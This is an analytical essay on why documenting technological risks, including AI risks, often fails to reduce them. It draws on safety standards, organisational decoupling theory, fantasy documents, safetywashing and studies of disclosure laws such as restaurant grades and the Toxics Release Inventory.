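# The gap between documenting a technological risk and reducing it

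## The steps from a named risk to a smaller one

Risk documentation is any work that names, measures, analyses or publishes a danger. Examples include a scientific paper, an audit, a plant manager's unpublished list of hazards, and the report that a software company issues with a new product. Mitigation is a change that makes a harm less likely or less severe. People usually document a risk hoping that somebody will mitigate it. Often nobody does, sometimes for decades, and researchers disagree about why that happens and whether it is always a failure. The dispute is older than artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers now have more cases to consider because developers, governments and academics have published a great deal about the dangers of AI systems within a few years.

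Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), an international guide for people who draft technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Anything that lowers a risk has to change at least one of these factors, and describing the hazard does that only if somebody reads the description and acts differently.

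### Five stages, one of which lowers the risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The paper is about frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, but these stages come from standards that apply to any product and are easier to illustrate with a bench saw.

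In planning, the manufacturer decides what the assessment will cover (the saw's use only in a workshop, or also in a garage with children nearby) and how much risk it will accept. In identification, its engineers list the ways the saw can injure someone. In analysis, they estimate how often each injury will happen and how bad it will be. In evaluation, they compare these estimates with the limit the manufacturer set during planning. If the risk exceeds that limit, they move to mitigation, where they change the saw and then reassess it, repeating the process until the remaining risk is tolerable.

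By the end of evaluation, the company may have documented the saw's risks very well, but the saw still cuts off fingers at the same rate as before. Planning, identification, analysis and evaluation produce knowledge and a decision, and only mitigation changes the product or how people use it.

Stopping at evaluation can be right. All products carry some risk, as ISO/IEC point out, and when assessors find a risk tolerable, the manufacturer may sell the product. A documented risk with no mitigation therefore does not prove that anything went wrong. To judge whether something did, one has to know whether somebody compared the risk with a limit, and who set that limit.

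In some general management standards, "risk treatment" includes accepting a risk or passing it to somebody else, such as an insurer. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from "mitigation" because neither reduces harm.

### Why a warning ranks last

Measures that do reduce risk differ in how far anyone can rely on them, and ISO/IEC put them in a fixed order of priority:

1. inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or shrinks it by changing the product itself;
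2. guards and protective devices, which leave the hazard in place and put something between it and the user;
3. information for end users, such as instructions and warning labels.

A protection built into the product will probably go on working, whereas guards can break or be removed, and users may not follow instructions. Manufacturers therefore may not offer information as a substitute for safe design or guards. ISO/IEC still list information among the possible risk reduction measures, since a warning that the user obeys can prevent an injury. But they caution against unnecessary information because it makes the essential warnings less valuable, so a longer document can protect people less well than a short one.

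Ziosi and colleagues apply this order to AI. They place filtering the training data nearest to safe design, since it aims to prevent a model from ever learning, say, how to assist a biological attack. Next come training methods that shape the model's behaviour, then filters and monitors around the model, and finally measures that work through other people, including documentation. The order fits AI only loosely. The evidence they review suggests that filtering can keep knowledge of complex technical subjects out of a model but does much less against simple tendencies such as toxic language, so an AI developer cannot assume that the earliest intervention is the most effective.

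The paper says documentation "does not reduce risk directly", but still gives it a critical role, because a hospital or a bank that builds on someone else's model needs to know how the developer tested it and where it fails. It treats monitoring in much the same way. A monitor detects trouble, and its value depends on whether the alarm leads to a human review, a restriction of access or a rollback. The paper lists as an open problem how to write documents that reliably reduce risk, "rather than merely increasing transparency". It classes this as a shortcoming of implementation, meaning that the field already agrees on the principle but has not put it into practice.

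### The documents of AI risk

A model card is a short published description of an AI model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and covers the tests, risks and safeguards of a whole AI system, and developers usually publish it at release. Publishing pre-release test results in one of these cards has become common practice, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments commissioned the report, a survey of the evidence, after their 2023 summit on AI safety.

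A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually consists mainly of if-then commitments. For example, a company might commit to tightening security and restricting deployment if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Some frameworks refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

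An audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation, by insiders or outsiders, to find risks or check performance against a standard. A risk register, which many industries keep, lists risks with their priority, the person responsible for each and the plan for dealing with it. Frontier safety frameworks also have a place for planned actions, but not for the person responsible. Model cards have a place for neither, so readers decide what to do about the risks described.

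Incident databases record harms after they happen. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied one of the largest, the AI Incident Database. Its founders modeled it on aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents in depth and publish their findings so that the whole industry can fix the fault. The AI database has no investigators and relies on news reports, which seldom contain enough technical detail for developers to learn from.

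By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Editors had tagged 48 incidents (5%) with a response, meaning a public acknowledgement from a company or person allegedly responsible. Ziosi and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a gap between reporting and mitigation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023, and the share among incidents added since then is 5.8%. An acknowledgement also doesn't mean the fault was repaired, and a company can repair a fault without telling a journalist. The figure does show that outsiders can rarely see whether a reported incident changed anything.

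### What a catalogue of mitigations counts

Documentation seems out of place in a list of mitigations if it does not reduce risk directly. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) classified 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and researchers published between 2023 and 2025. They define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk" and say they included only items that meet this definition. Yet 171 items, or 21%, fall under "Transparency & Accountability", a category whose examples include model cards, summaries of risk assessments and contributions to incident databases. Technical and security measures, which act on the model or its surroundings, account for 101 items, or 12%.

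The category also covers things other than paperwork, such as users' right to appeal. But the items on system documentation (37), risk disclosure (44), incident reporting (30) and governance disclosure (24) alone add up to 135, which is still more than the technical total. Another 127 items concern testing and auditing, and most of these would belong under analysis in the five-stage scheme.

These totals are weak evidence of what companies do. Two government documents, one American and one British, supply 373 of the 831 items, so the proportions partly reflect how finely officials divided up their advice. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a measure appears may not reflect its importance or how widely it is adopted, and they did not evaluate whether any of the measures works.

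The classification matters when someone uses the catalogue as a scorecard. A company could adopt all 135 documentation items, report 135 mitigations to its board, and go on selling the same model in the same way. A regulator who counted items would record progress. The temptation to count them is real, because the frameworks that governments and international bodies began to set up in 2025 focus prominently on transparency requirements, model evaluations and incident reporting, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

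There is a reasonable case for counting documentation as mitigation. Suppose a hospital reads in a model card that a diagnostic model performs badly on children's scans, and stops using it for children. The risk has fallen, and it would not have fallen without the card. But it was the hospital's decision that reduced the risk, and the card would be counted as mitigation in the catalogue even if the hospital had never opened it. Bengio and colleagues avoid some of this problem by listing documentation, risk registers and incident reporting under "risk governance", separately from mitigation. Even their mitigation list includes acceptable use policies, which are also only texts until someone enforces them.

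Lists of mitigations drawn from real events can also include responses that do not reduce harm. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, applied the taxonomy to 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found descriptions of some response in 6,893 of them. They had to add a category for withdrawing or restricting a product, which is one of the most direct forms of mitigation. They also added "Avoidance & Denial", for companies that reject responsibility or dispute that any harm occurred, and they describe such responses as serving to limit liability rather than reduce harm. In one of their worked examples, about disturbing videos on YouTube's app for children, the extracted mitigations include YouTube's apology as well as its removal of more than 50 channels. The apology may have been sincere, but it did not remove any videos from the app. A language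 model assigned the labels and the researchers checked samples, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

### One hundred documented risks

A small calculation helps to keep the steps apart. The numbers are invented and describe no real organisation.

| Step | Risks remaining | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone documents the risk | 100 | – |
| The document reaches a person with authority to act | 60 | 60% |
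| That person puts a measure in place | 30 | 50% |
| The measure works | 15 | 50% |

The chance that a documented risk becomes a smaller one is the product of the three shares, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. Evaluators call what an activity produces its output and the resulting change in the world its outcome. Here the output is 100 documents and the outcome is 15 reduced risks. Outputs are much easier to count, which is why figures such as twelve frameworks or 962 incidents are plentiful. Measuring outcomes requires comparing the harm with what it would otherwise have been, and a small number of accidents does not necessarily mean a low risk, as ISO/IEC note. Several jurisdictions have recently passed laws on AI transparency, but Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess the laws' effect on risk outcomes in any detail.

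Improving some steps would help more than improving others. If every document reached someone with authority, the 15 would rise to 25. Having every such person act on what they received would double the 15 to 30, as would having every measure work. Writing twice as many documents would also give 30, but only if the shares held steady. If the people in charge have time to consider only 60 documents, the second hundred adds nothing. Ziosi and colleagues mention that regulators already face possible overload from the growing volume of incident reports.

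The table gives every risk equal weight, but risks differ in size, and one neglected risk could outweigh the 15 reduced ones. Some of the other 85 may already have been tolerable. A measure can also cause harm, because reducing one risk sometimes creates another.

Four views of the gap between documentation and mitigation differ largely in which row of this table they worry about.

Some scholars hold that organisations write risk documents mainly to gain legitimacy with regulators, investors and the public, whose approval they need. The documents have served their purpose once those audiences have seen them, whether or not a copy reaches a manager with a budget. On this view, the break comes immediately after the 100, and the low yield follows from that purpose. Sociologists call this kind of gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice "decoupling".

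Advocates of disclosure would object to the second row because the person with authority to act may work outside the organisation that creates the risk. Customers can buy elsewhere, regulators can investigate, courts can award damages, and rivals can advertise a safer product. They would argue that publication offers another way to reduce the 40 risks that never reached a decision-maker inside the organisation and the 30 that a decision-maker did not act on.

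Others think the problem lies between the 60 and the 30. The people in charge have the document and understand it, but they commission another study. On this view, they already know enough to decide, and more research replaces the decision it was supposed to inform.

Others look at the last row, where half the measures do not work, and conclude instead that people acted before they understood the risk. They would study longer and intervene later. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between these last two positions an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In the invented example, suppose that a year of further study would raise the share of measures that work from 50% to 80%. Then 24 risks would shrink instead of 15, but the 15 that prompt action would have reduced would continue at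 full size for that year. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how much harm those 15 would do in that time and on whether the study delivers the improvement.

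## The view that risk documents mainly serve legitimacy

Organisations keep many departments, programmes and written procedures that have little bearing on their daily work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that organisations adopt such structures partly because outsiders expect to see them. The usual explanation at the time was that formal structure helps managers coordinate complicated work, but researchers kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules and nobody carried out decisions.

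Once legislators, insurers and courts agree that a responsible company has a safety department, a company without one looks negligent. It may face higher premiums, lawsuits or, at worst, the closure of its buildings by the state. A company therefore benefits from having a safety department even if it prevents no injuries. Similarly, a No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

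The rules that come with the structure are written for every organisation and seldom fit the work of a particular one. Managers could enforce them strictly and get less done, or admit to ignoring them and lose the organisation's good standing. Meyer and Rowan expected many managers instead to keep the rules officially in place, let staff work as circumstances require, and avoid inspecting closely enough to reveal the difference. Trustees, accrediting agencies and government departments help to sustain this practice, known as decoupling, because they often accept credentials and reports at face value.

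Meyer and Rowan wrote that even if nobody reads or believes economic forecasts, they reassure investors, and managers can point to them as proof of prudence if the plan fails. Many risk assessments can also serve a company in these ways without any engineer reading them.

This view doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to keep things running, and they took no position on whether such organisations serve society worse overall. On their account, a sincere safety manager at a well-meaning company could still produce documents that change nothing.

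Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to depend most on appearances where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. What a school has taught its graduates, for example, is much harder to inspect than a car. Risk reduction is similarly hard to judge, since a year without accidents may only reflect luck. If they are right, risk management is a likely place to find paperwork separated from practice. But their article is theoretical, and the evidence came later.

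### Following the policy and missing the goal

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, such as a smoking ban that nobody enforces. In means-ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy faithfully but it does not serve its purpose. A review of the research, *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), gives the example of the British police, who introduced part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

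It can be hard to tell whether a policy was a poor means to its end or was never really carried out. It was a poor means if senior officers approved every request and few people applied, but if the officers quietly turned applicants down, they never really carried it out.

Bromley and Powell think that means-ends decoupling is now the more common form and does more damage. Regulators, auditors and campaigners check more often whether organisations follow their own policies, so organisations have to follow them. But it is much easier for an inspector to check whether a company held its quarterly risk review than whether the review made anyone safer. Bromley and Powell argue that organisations under this kind of scrutiny grow more complex, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their core goals.

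In the invented example of one hundred documented risks, policy-practice decoupling accounts for the risks that no one puts a measure in place for, and means-ends decoupling accounts for those whose measures do not work. Exposing hypocrisy would help only with the first group. If a company honestly follows a useless procedure, an auditor who compares its conduct with its policy will find nothing wrong.

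### When courts accept the form

Some of the best evidence comes from employment law. *Organizations and Law*, Talking About Organizations' discussion of the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research, recounts that the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organisations. It found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and that employers responded by expanding formal protections.

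Edelman came to see many of these protections as symbolic compliance, in which an employer adopts the visible form of a rule without making the change the rule was meant to bring about. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018), Dobbin's review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, describes how such measures gained legal force. Employers' lawyers kept citing grievance procedures as evidence that their clients did not tolerate harassment. Judges at first mentioned the procedures occasionally, then treated them as relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as part of a defence in some harassment cases. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what counts as obeying it.

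Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. They found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures. The correlation does not prove that the paperwork decided the cases, because a judge who already favours the employer may cite its policy to justify the ruling.

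If the same thing happens with technological risks, a document could fail to reduce a danger and also gradually change what regulators ask for. An agency that once demanded evidence that a chemical plant was safe might end up checking only whether the plant had filed its safety report. The plant's managers would then have less reason to spend money on anything beyond the report.

### Protecting the author of the report

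In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, distinguishes the primary risks that writers of risk documents handle for others from the secondary risks they face themselves. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are badly wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation when somebody discovers the error. Power argues that professions, insurers and governments, whose job is to handle primary risks for other people, increasingly spend their effort on their own secondary risks.

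Reducing a risk and establishing legitimacy can call for different documents. Suppose an engineer believes that a particular valve will probably fail within a year. Writing "Replace this valve in March" would help the plant manager, but the engineer would look foolish if the valve turned out to be sound. A list of forty components, each of which "requires continued monitoring", is much safer for the engineer, because the valve will be on the list if it fails. But the list doesn't help the manager decide what to replace.

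Power's own examples come from offices. University staff write blander references for their students than they used to, so employers now discount them and hire consultants to make their own checks. When Britain tightened its money-laundering rules, the press expected accountants and lawyers to protect themselves by sending the authorities a great many reports. Each of these people behaves sensibly, but together they produce a large volume of text from which readers learn little. Power doubts that changing the liability laws would reduce the habit much.

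Power also considers the objection that primary and secondary risks could be the same for a company whose main asset is its reputation, since it may have to protect that reputation to survive. He replies that individual employees still fear blame, whatever is good for the company. His lecture argues from illustrations and does not measure how much time goes into self-protection, so it is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of its scale.

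### Four ways to keep a problem out of sight

Sometimes a document reaches the people in charge, but they would prefer not to know what is in it. In *Uncomfortable knowledge*, the anthropologist Steve Rayner (2012) argues that because institutions have to simplify the world to act in it, they exclude much of what people know, especially anything that contradicts the simplified picture. He names four ways they do this.

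Suppose workers at a factory report dizziness and suspect a solvent. Denial would mean that the managers refuse to acknowledge the reports. Dismissal would mean that they acknowledge the reports but reject them, perhaps because a worker took the air readings with an uncalibrated meter. Diversion would mean that they set up an activity that draws attention away from the problem, such as a campaign about sleep and exercise. Displacement would mean that they commission a computer model of solvent exposure and then focus on improving the model's results.

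Displacement is the most relevant of the four to risk documentation, and probably the hardest to notice. Managers usually have a good reason to create the representation, since nobody can take in the exposure of 500 workers at a glance. The problem starts when they mistake a better number for a safer factory. They can lower the modelled exposure by fitting a new ventilation system or, more cheaply, by assuming that workers wear their masks all day, and both methods produce the same improvement on a chart.

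A programme to restore Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast of the United States, had a similar problem. Its staff used a computer model to predict how far pollution would fall as farms and towns adopted agreed measures. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the programme's reports mixed these predictions with measurements from the water without clearly separating them. Readers could not tell how much of the reported progress had taken place in the bay, and the reports may have given a more favourable picture than the measurements justified. This could happen without officials deceiving anyone, and the model was still useful for planning.

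A risk register encourages the same substitution. A manager writes a planned control beside an entry, the entry's colour changes from red to amber, and the committee moves on to the next item before anyone has installed the control. This displacement is harder to criticise than denying a risk, because there are meetings, budgets and competent staff, and the figures improve.

Measuring a danger can also make people comfortable with it. In *Organizing risk*, Hardy, Maguire and colleagues (2020) describe how analysts "normalise" a risk by measuring it and setting a tolerable level, after which people take it for granted. This may be reasonable if the estimate is sound, but it is a serious mistake when the estimate rests on guesses, as it did in the best-known cases in this literature.

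### Plans for disasters nobody could manage

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The sociologist Lee Clarke, who had been studying plans for nuclear war, went to Alaska to research the response. In the public library at Valdez, where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

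The oil industry had spill plans. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press, 2010), Clarke recalls that the industry claimed it could respond successfully to a spill of 8.4 million gallons and clean it up in two months. He also gives the planners' figures for what would happen to 4,000 barrels of oil.

| What the planners expected | Barrels | Share |
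|---|---|---|
| Oil weathers or evaporates | 400 | 10% |
| Skimmers collect it at sea | 1,000 | 25% |
| Oil disperses in the water | 1,000 | 25% |
| Crews recover it from the shore | 1,500 | 37.5% |
| Nobody recovers it | 100 | 2.5% |

Crews would thus recover 2,500 barrels, or 62.5% of the oil. Clarke would call a response successful if it recovered 20%, and he says that no response to a spill on open water had ever done so. To reach their figures, the planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where clean-up can work, and applied them almost unchanged to a large spill. Government officials approved the plans without demanding realistic tests of the equipment.

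In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke calls such texts fantasy documents, plans that reassure an audience but have no realistic chance of working. A merely optimistic plan may also fail, but the planners behind a fantasy document have no relevant experience of success and write as if they did.

Clarke found the same borrowing in plans for evacuating Long Island. The Long Island Lighting Company had built the Shoreham nuclear station on the island's north shore, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal regulators would not license a reactor without an emergency plan. The county government concluded in 1983 that no plan could get residents out safely and refused to take part. The company then wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic.

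In his review of the book, Guillén (2001) explains why Clarke thought such plans unrealistic. Moving hundreds of thousands of people takes a long time even if they all cooperate, and emergency workers might look after their own families first. Electricity companies had long experience of storms and other natural disasters, so they reused their plans for those events for a reactor accident. But repair crews usually go out after a storm has passed, whereas bus drivers in a nuclear emergency would have to drive towards the danger. By treating the accident as a kind of storm, planners could present something deeply uncertain as an acceptable risk.

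Later events at Shoreham do not fit the theory very well. The plan failed to reassure the county or the state, and opponents used its weaknesses to keep the station closed. In 1989 the company agreed to hand the plant to New York State for one dollar, and it never produced electricity commercially. The legal duty to write a plan gave local officials something specific to attack, and they removed the risk altogether. Guillén notes that Clarke himself saw fantasy documents as products of conflict among companies, regulators, courts and protesters, rather than something elites simply impose.

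Guillén mainly criticises Clarke for wavering over the effect of the documents. In places Clarke suggests that organisations go on working exactly as before, which would make a fantasy document wasted effort. Elsewhere he suggests that people who believe in the plan become less vigilant and neglect prevention, so the document would make an accident more likely. Guillén suspects that the documents do make things worse, but thinks Clarke needed better evidence to show it.

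Organisations also write such documents after disasters. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that officials often publish "lessons learned" reports to prove that somebody in authority has done something, and that these reports generally do not address the real causes. Testing whether an organisation has learned from a rare event is hard, so people tend to ignore the report after publication and nobody faces consequences. Critics of safety cases make a related complaint about arguments that companies write mainly to satisfy a regulator.

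### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Critics of AI companies call this "ethics washing" or "safetywashing". Both terms are modelled on "greenwashing", a 1980s term for businesses advertising small environmental gestures while continuing to pollute.

Ethics washing means using ethical principles, boards or debates to deflect criticism or avoid binding rules. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, used the term in a 2018 essay on ethics as an escape from regulation. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger brought it to a wider audience in a newspaper article in April 2019. He had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and complained that the group had dropped its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons. He still thought the resulting guidelines were the best in the world.

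Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in a 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, for efforts that make AI companies or their products look safer than they are. Ren, Basart and colleagues used it more narrowly in *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of tests used to measure AI safety. They found that scores on many of these tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. This is close to Rayner's displacement, since the hazard may not decrease when the score improves.

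People who use either word are usually accusing somebody of bad faith, which outsiders can rarely prove. Meyer and Rowan's theory doesn't depend on bad faith. A company's ethics team may believe in its work and still have no influence over what the company sells, and whether anyone intended that makes little difference to the people the product harms.

### A preparedness ranking meets a pandemic

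Researchers chose cases like the Alaskan oil plans because the plans had failed. The Global Health Security Index offers a broader test because it scored nearly every country shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published it in October 2019 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They asked 140 questions about each of 195 countries, including questions on disease surveillance, laboratories and emergency planning. They answered them from public information, so a country could gain points partly for what its government had documented.

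The average score was about 40 out of 100, and the report concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported more than 800,000 deaths from COVID-19, and New Zealand had reported about fifty.

Early statistical studies seemed to confirm that the ranking was worthless as a forecast. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how well members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, responded to the virus. A larger analysis in *The Lancet* in 2022, which covered 177 countries and adjusted for factors such as age, found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. It did find fewer infections in countries whose people trusted the government and one another.

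Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different result. They thought that earlier comparisons had made well-prepared countries look worse because those countries counted their deaths more fully. If 10,000 people die in one country and it records 90% of the deaths, it reports 9,000. If 15,000 die in another country of the same size and it records 40%, it reports only 6,000 and appears to have done better. Richer countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus killed far more old people than young ones. They therefore used excess mortality, which is deaths above the number normally expected, and adjusted it for age and national income. After these changes, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths.

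That result is uncertain. It held with one set of mortality estimates but not with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which relied more heavily on reported deaths. Many poor countries do not register every death, so all such estimates depend partly on modelling. Some members of the team had also helped to produce the Index. Even if the association is real, the plans may not make much difference, because competent governments may both write better plans and handle epidemics better.

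The evidence is too mixed to show that preparedness on paper had no practical value, and the contrast between the United States and New Zealand proves less than people often claim. But the top-ranked country clearly did not perform as well as its score implied. The Index measured the resources governments had more than whether their leaders would use them, and a legitimacy theorist would expect a gap between the two.

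### Can anything count against the theory?

A sceptic might object that the theory can explain any outcome. If a company publishes a risk report and changes nothing, the report was symbolic. If the company does act, it was protecting its legitimacy by more demanding means. If it publishes nothing, it was avoiding inspection, which Meyer and Rowan also predict. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, by Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. If so, a regulator's satisfaction is not evidence that a policy was more than symbolic.

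The view cannot be tested if "legitimacy" covers every motive a company could have, but more specific versions can be. Meyer and Rowan's account would be weakened if practice drifted furthest from policy in industries where customers can easily test the product, and Power's if professionals wrote more plainly as their liability grew. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, some deliberately and some without a plan. External pressure alone cannot account for that variation, so a researcher who calls a document symbolic should have evidence from inside the organisation as well as a bad outcome.

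Organisations can also come to carry out policies they first adopted for show. Jabbouri and colleagues note that growing scrutiny pushes them to do so. The change can also come from within. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting system largely for appearance. To keep up the appearance, the agency recruited people who knew the system, and as they gained influence, they began to apply it in earnest.

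The evidence from American workplaces is less bleak than Edelman's work on the courts might suggest. Dobbin finds her case overwhelming but allows that symbolic measures sometimes promote opportunity. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), his earlier study with Alexandra Kalev and Erin Kelly, compared 708 workplaces over three decades to see which diversity measures preceded an increase in the number of women and Black managers. Training programmes did little. The broadest gains came where employers had made a particular person or committee responsible for changing who became a manager, even though many of those employers were probably thinking of the courts as well.

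## The view that publishing a risk makes others act on it

A company that ignores its own risk assessment may behave differently once customers, investors and neighbours can read it. This is the main hope behind disclosure, which means telling people outside an organisation about a risk it creates. The US Congress has relied on disclosure since 1906, when it made food companies label their ingredients after journalists described filthy meatpacking plants. After the crash of 1929, it made companies that sell shares publish their earnings and liabilities. Since the mid-1980s, American legislators have used disclosure much more widely, for pollution, packaged food, schools and hospitals.

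*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) explains why a government might need to make companies disclose risks. A manufacturer knows more about its product than any buyer does, and usually has reasons to keep bad news about it private. Journalists and consumer groups can uncover some of that news, but unlike a government, they cannot force a company to answer or make every company measure the same thing in the same way. When a government requires this, buyers who want a safer product can find one, and companies selling dangerous products lose business. Officials do not have to know how to make the product safer, because they leave that to the company.

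Disclosure can work even if the company doesn't sincerely care about safety. Meyer and Rowan described organisations that adopt safety policies mainly because outsiders expect them. Such organisations should be especially sensitive to an embarrassing figure that outsiders can compare with a competitor's. So someone could accept most of the legitimacy view and still favour disclosure, if the law requires companies to publish numbers rather than statements of commitment.

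The prospect of publication can also influence companies before anything is published. Some American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their figures first came out. Fung and colleagues add that disclosure can help people inside a company push for improvements. For example, a safety manager who has asked for better equipment for years without success can tell the board that the accident figures will be made public.

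### From a published figure to a safer product

The mechanism has more steps than its supporters sometimes suggest. Fung and colleagues call it the "action cycle", an idea that also underlies the book by Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), *Full Disclosure*:

1. a government sets up a disclosure system;
2. organisations publish the information;
3. users notice it and weigh it;
4. users change what they do;
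5. the organisations notice that change and weigh it;
6. the organisations change their products or practices.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades illustrate the cycle. Inspectors score each restaurant on a 100-point checklist, taking off points for problems such as rodent droppings, and the owner must display the resulting A, B or C in the window. Diners who see a C go elsewhere, and the owner cleans the kitchen after seeing sales fall.

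Users act on information only if it meets three conditions. It must be valuable to them, meaning that they want to know it and have a real choice to make. It must reach them in a format, and at a time and place, that fit how they already make decisions. And they must be able to understand it. The letter in the window meets all three conditions. Figures on toxic releases fail the second for home buyers because estate agents do not display them, and nutrition labels often fail the third because many American shoppers do not know what "carbohydrate" or "calorie" means.

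The same conditions apply to the organisation when its users respond. A restaurant owner cares about falling sales, but also has to work out why they fell. A car maker may understand that buyers are avoiding a model because it rolls over, and still need three or four years to design another.

Even when every step works, the result may not be the one legislators wanted. Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosure that has effects from disclosure that is effective, using the example of a shopper choosing biscuits. Congress introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer. If the shopper uses the label to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the label has changed the purchase without lowering the risk of heart disease.

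Fung and colleagues then rated eight American disclosure systems from the existing research.

| What organisations disclose | Who mainly used it | Rating in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | Investors and analysts | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | Diners | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race, sex, income and area | Advocacy groups and bank regulators | Highly effective |
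| Nutrition facts on packaged food | Some health-conscious shoppers | Moderately effective |
| Toxic chemical releases | Legislators and regulators | Moderately effective |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Employers who buy chemicals | Moderately effective |
| Hospital and doctor report cards | Few patients | Ineffective |
| Plant closures and mass layoffs | Some displaced workers | Ineffective |

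These eight systems are probably better than average, because Fung and colleagues chose ones that were mature, had strong legal backing and had attracted a lot of research. Their book *Full Disclosure*, which covers eighteen policies, concludes that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive.

### Toxic chemicals by the pound

In 1984 a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Two years later Congress required American manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical every factory released into the air, water and land. The resulting public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, is one of the best-known examples of using disclosure instead of direct regulation.

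Investors reacted first. The economist James Hamilton (1995) and others found that share prices fell after the first round of disclosures, when news reports revealed surprisingly high releases at many listed companies. This suggests that investors learned something new and expected it to cost the companies money, perhaps through lawsuits or stricter rules. But Fung and colleagues describe the reaction as short-lived and found little sign that other users responded over the long term. Researchers detected no effect on house prices, and most advocacy groups did not make the data central to their campaigns.

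Reported releases nevertheless declined substantially over the following decade, and regulators came to see the Inventory as one of the federal government's most effective tools against pollution. Researchers dispute how much of the decline was real. Some companies changed only how they estimated their releases or what they counted as a release, which lowered the reported figure without reducing actual releases. Others replaced a listed chemical with a substitute that was not necessarily less toxic. The size and even the direction of the changes also varied widely by state, industry and year.

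Measuring releases by weight makes this worse, since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. For example, a hypothetical factory might cut its releases of a mild solvent from 100,000 pounds to 10,000 and begin releasing 1,000 pounds of a substance that is 500 times as toxic. Its reported total would fall by 89%, to 11,000 pounds, but its releases weighted by toxicity would rise from the equivalent of 100,000 pounds of solvent to 510,000. Journalists who ranked the "worst polluters" by weight gave managers a reason to make this kind of trade. The harm also depends on how many people live downwind, which the total in pounds leaves out.

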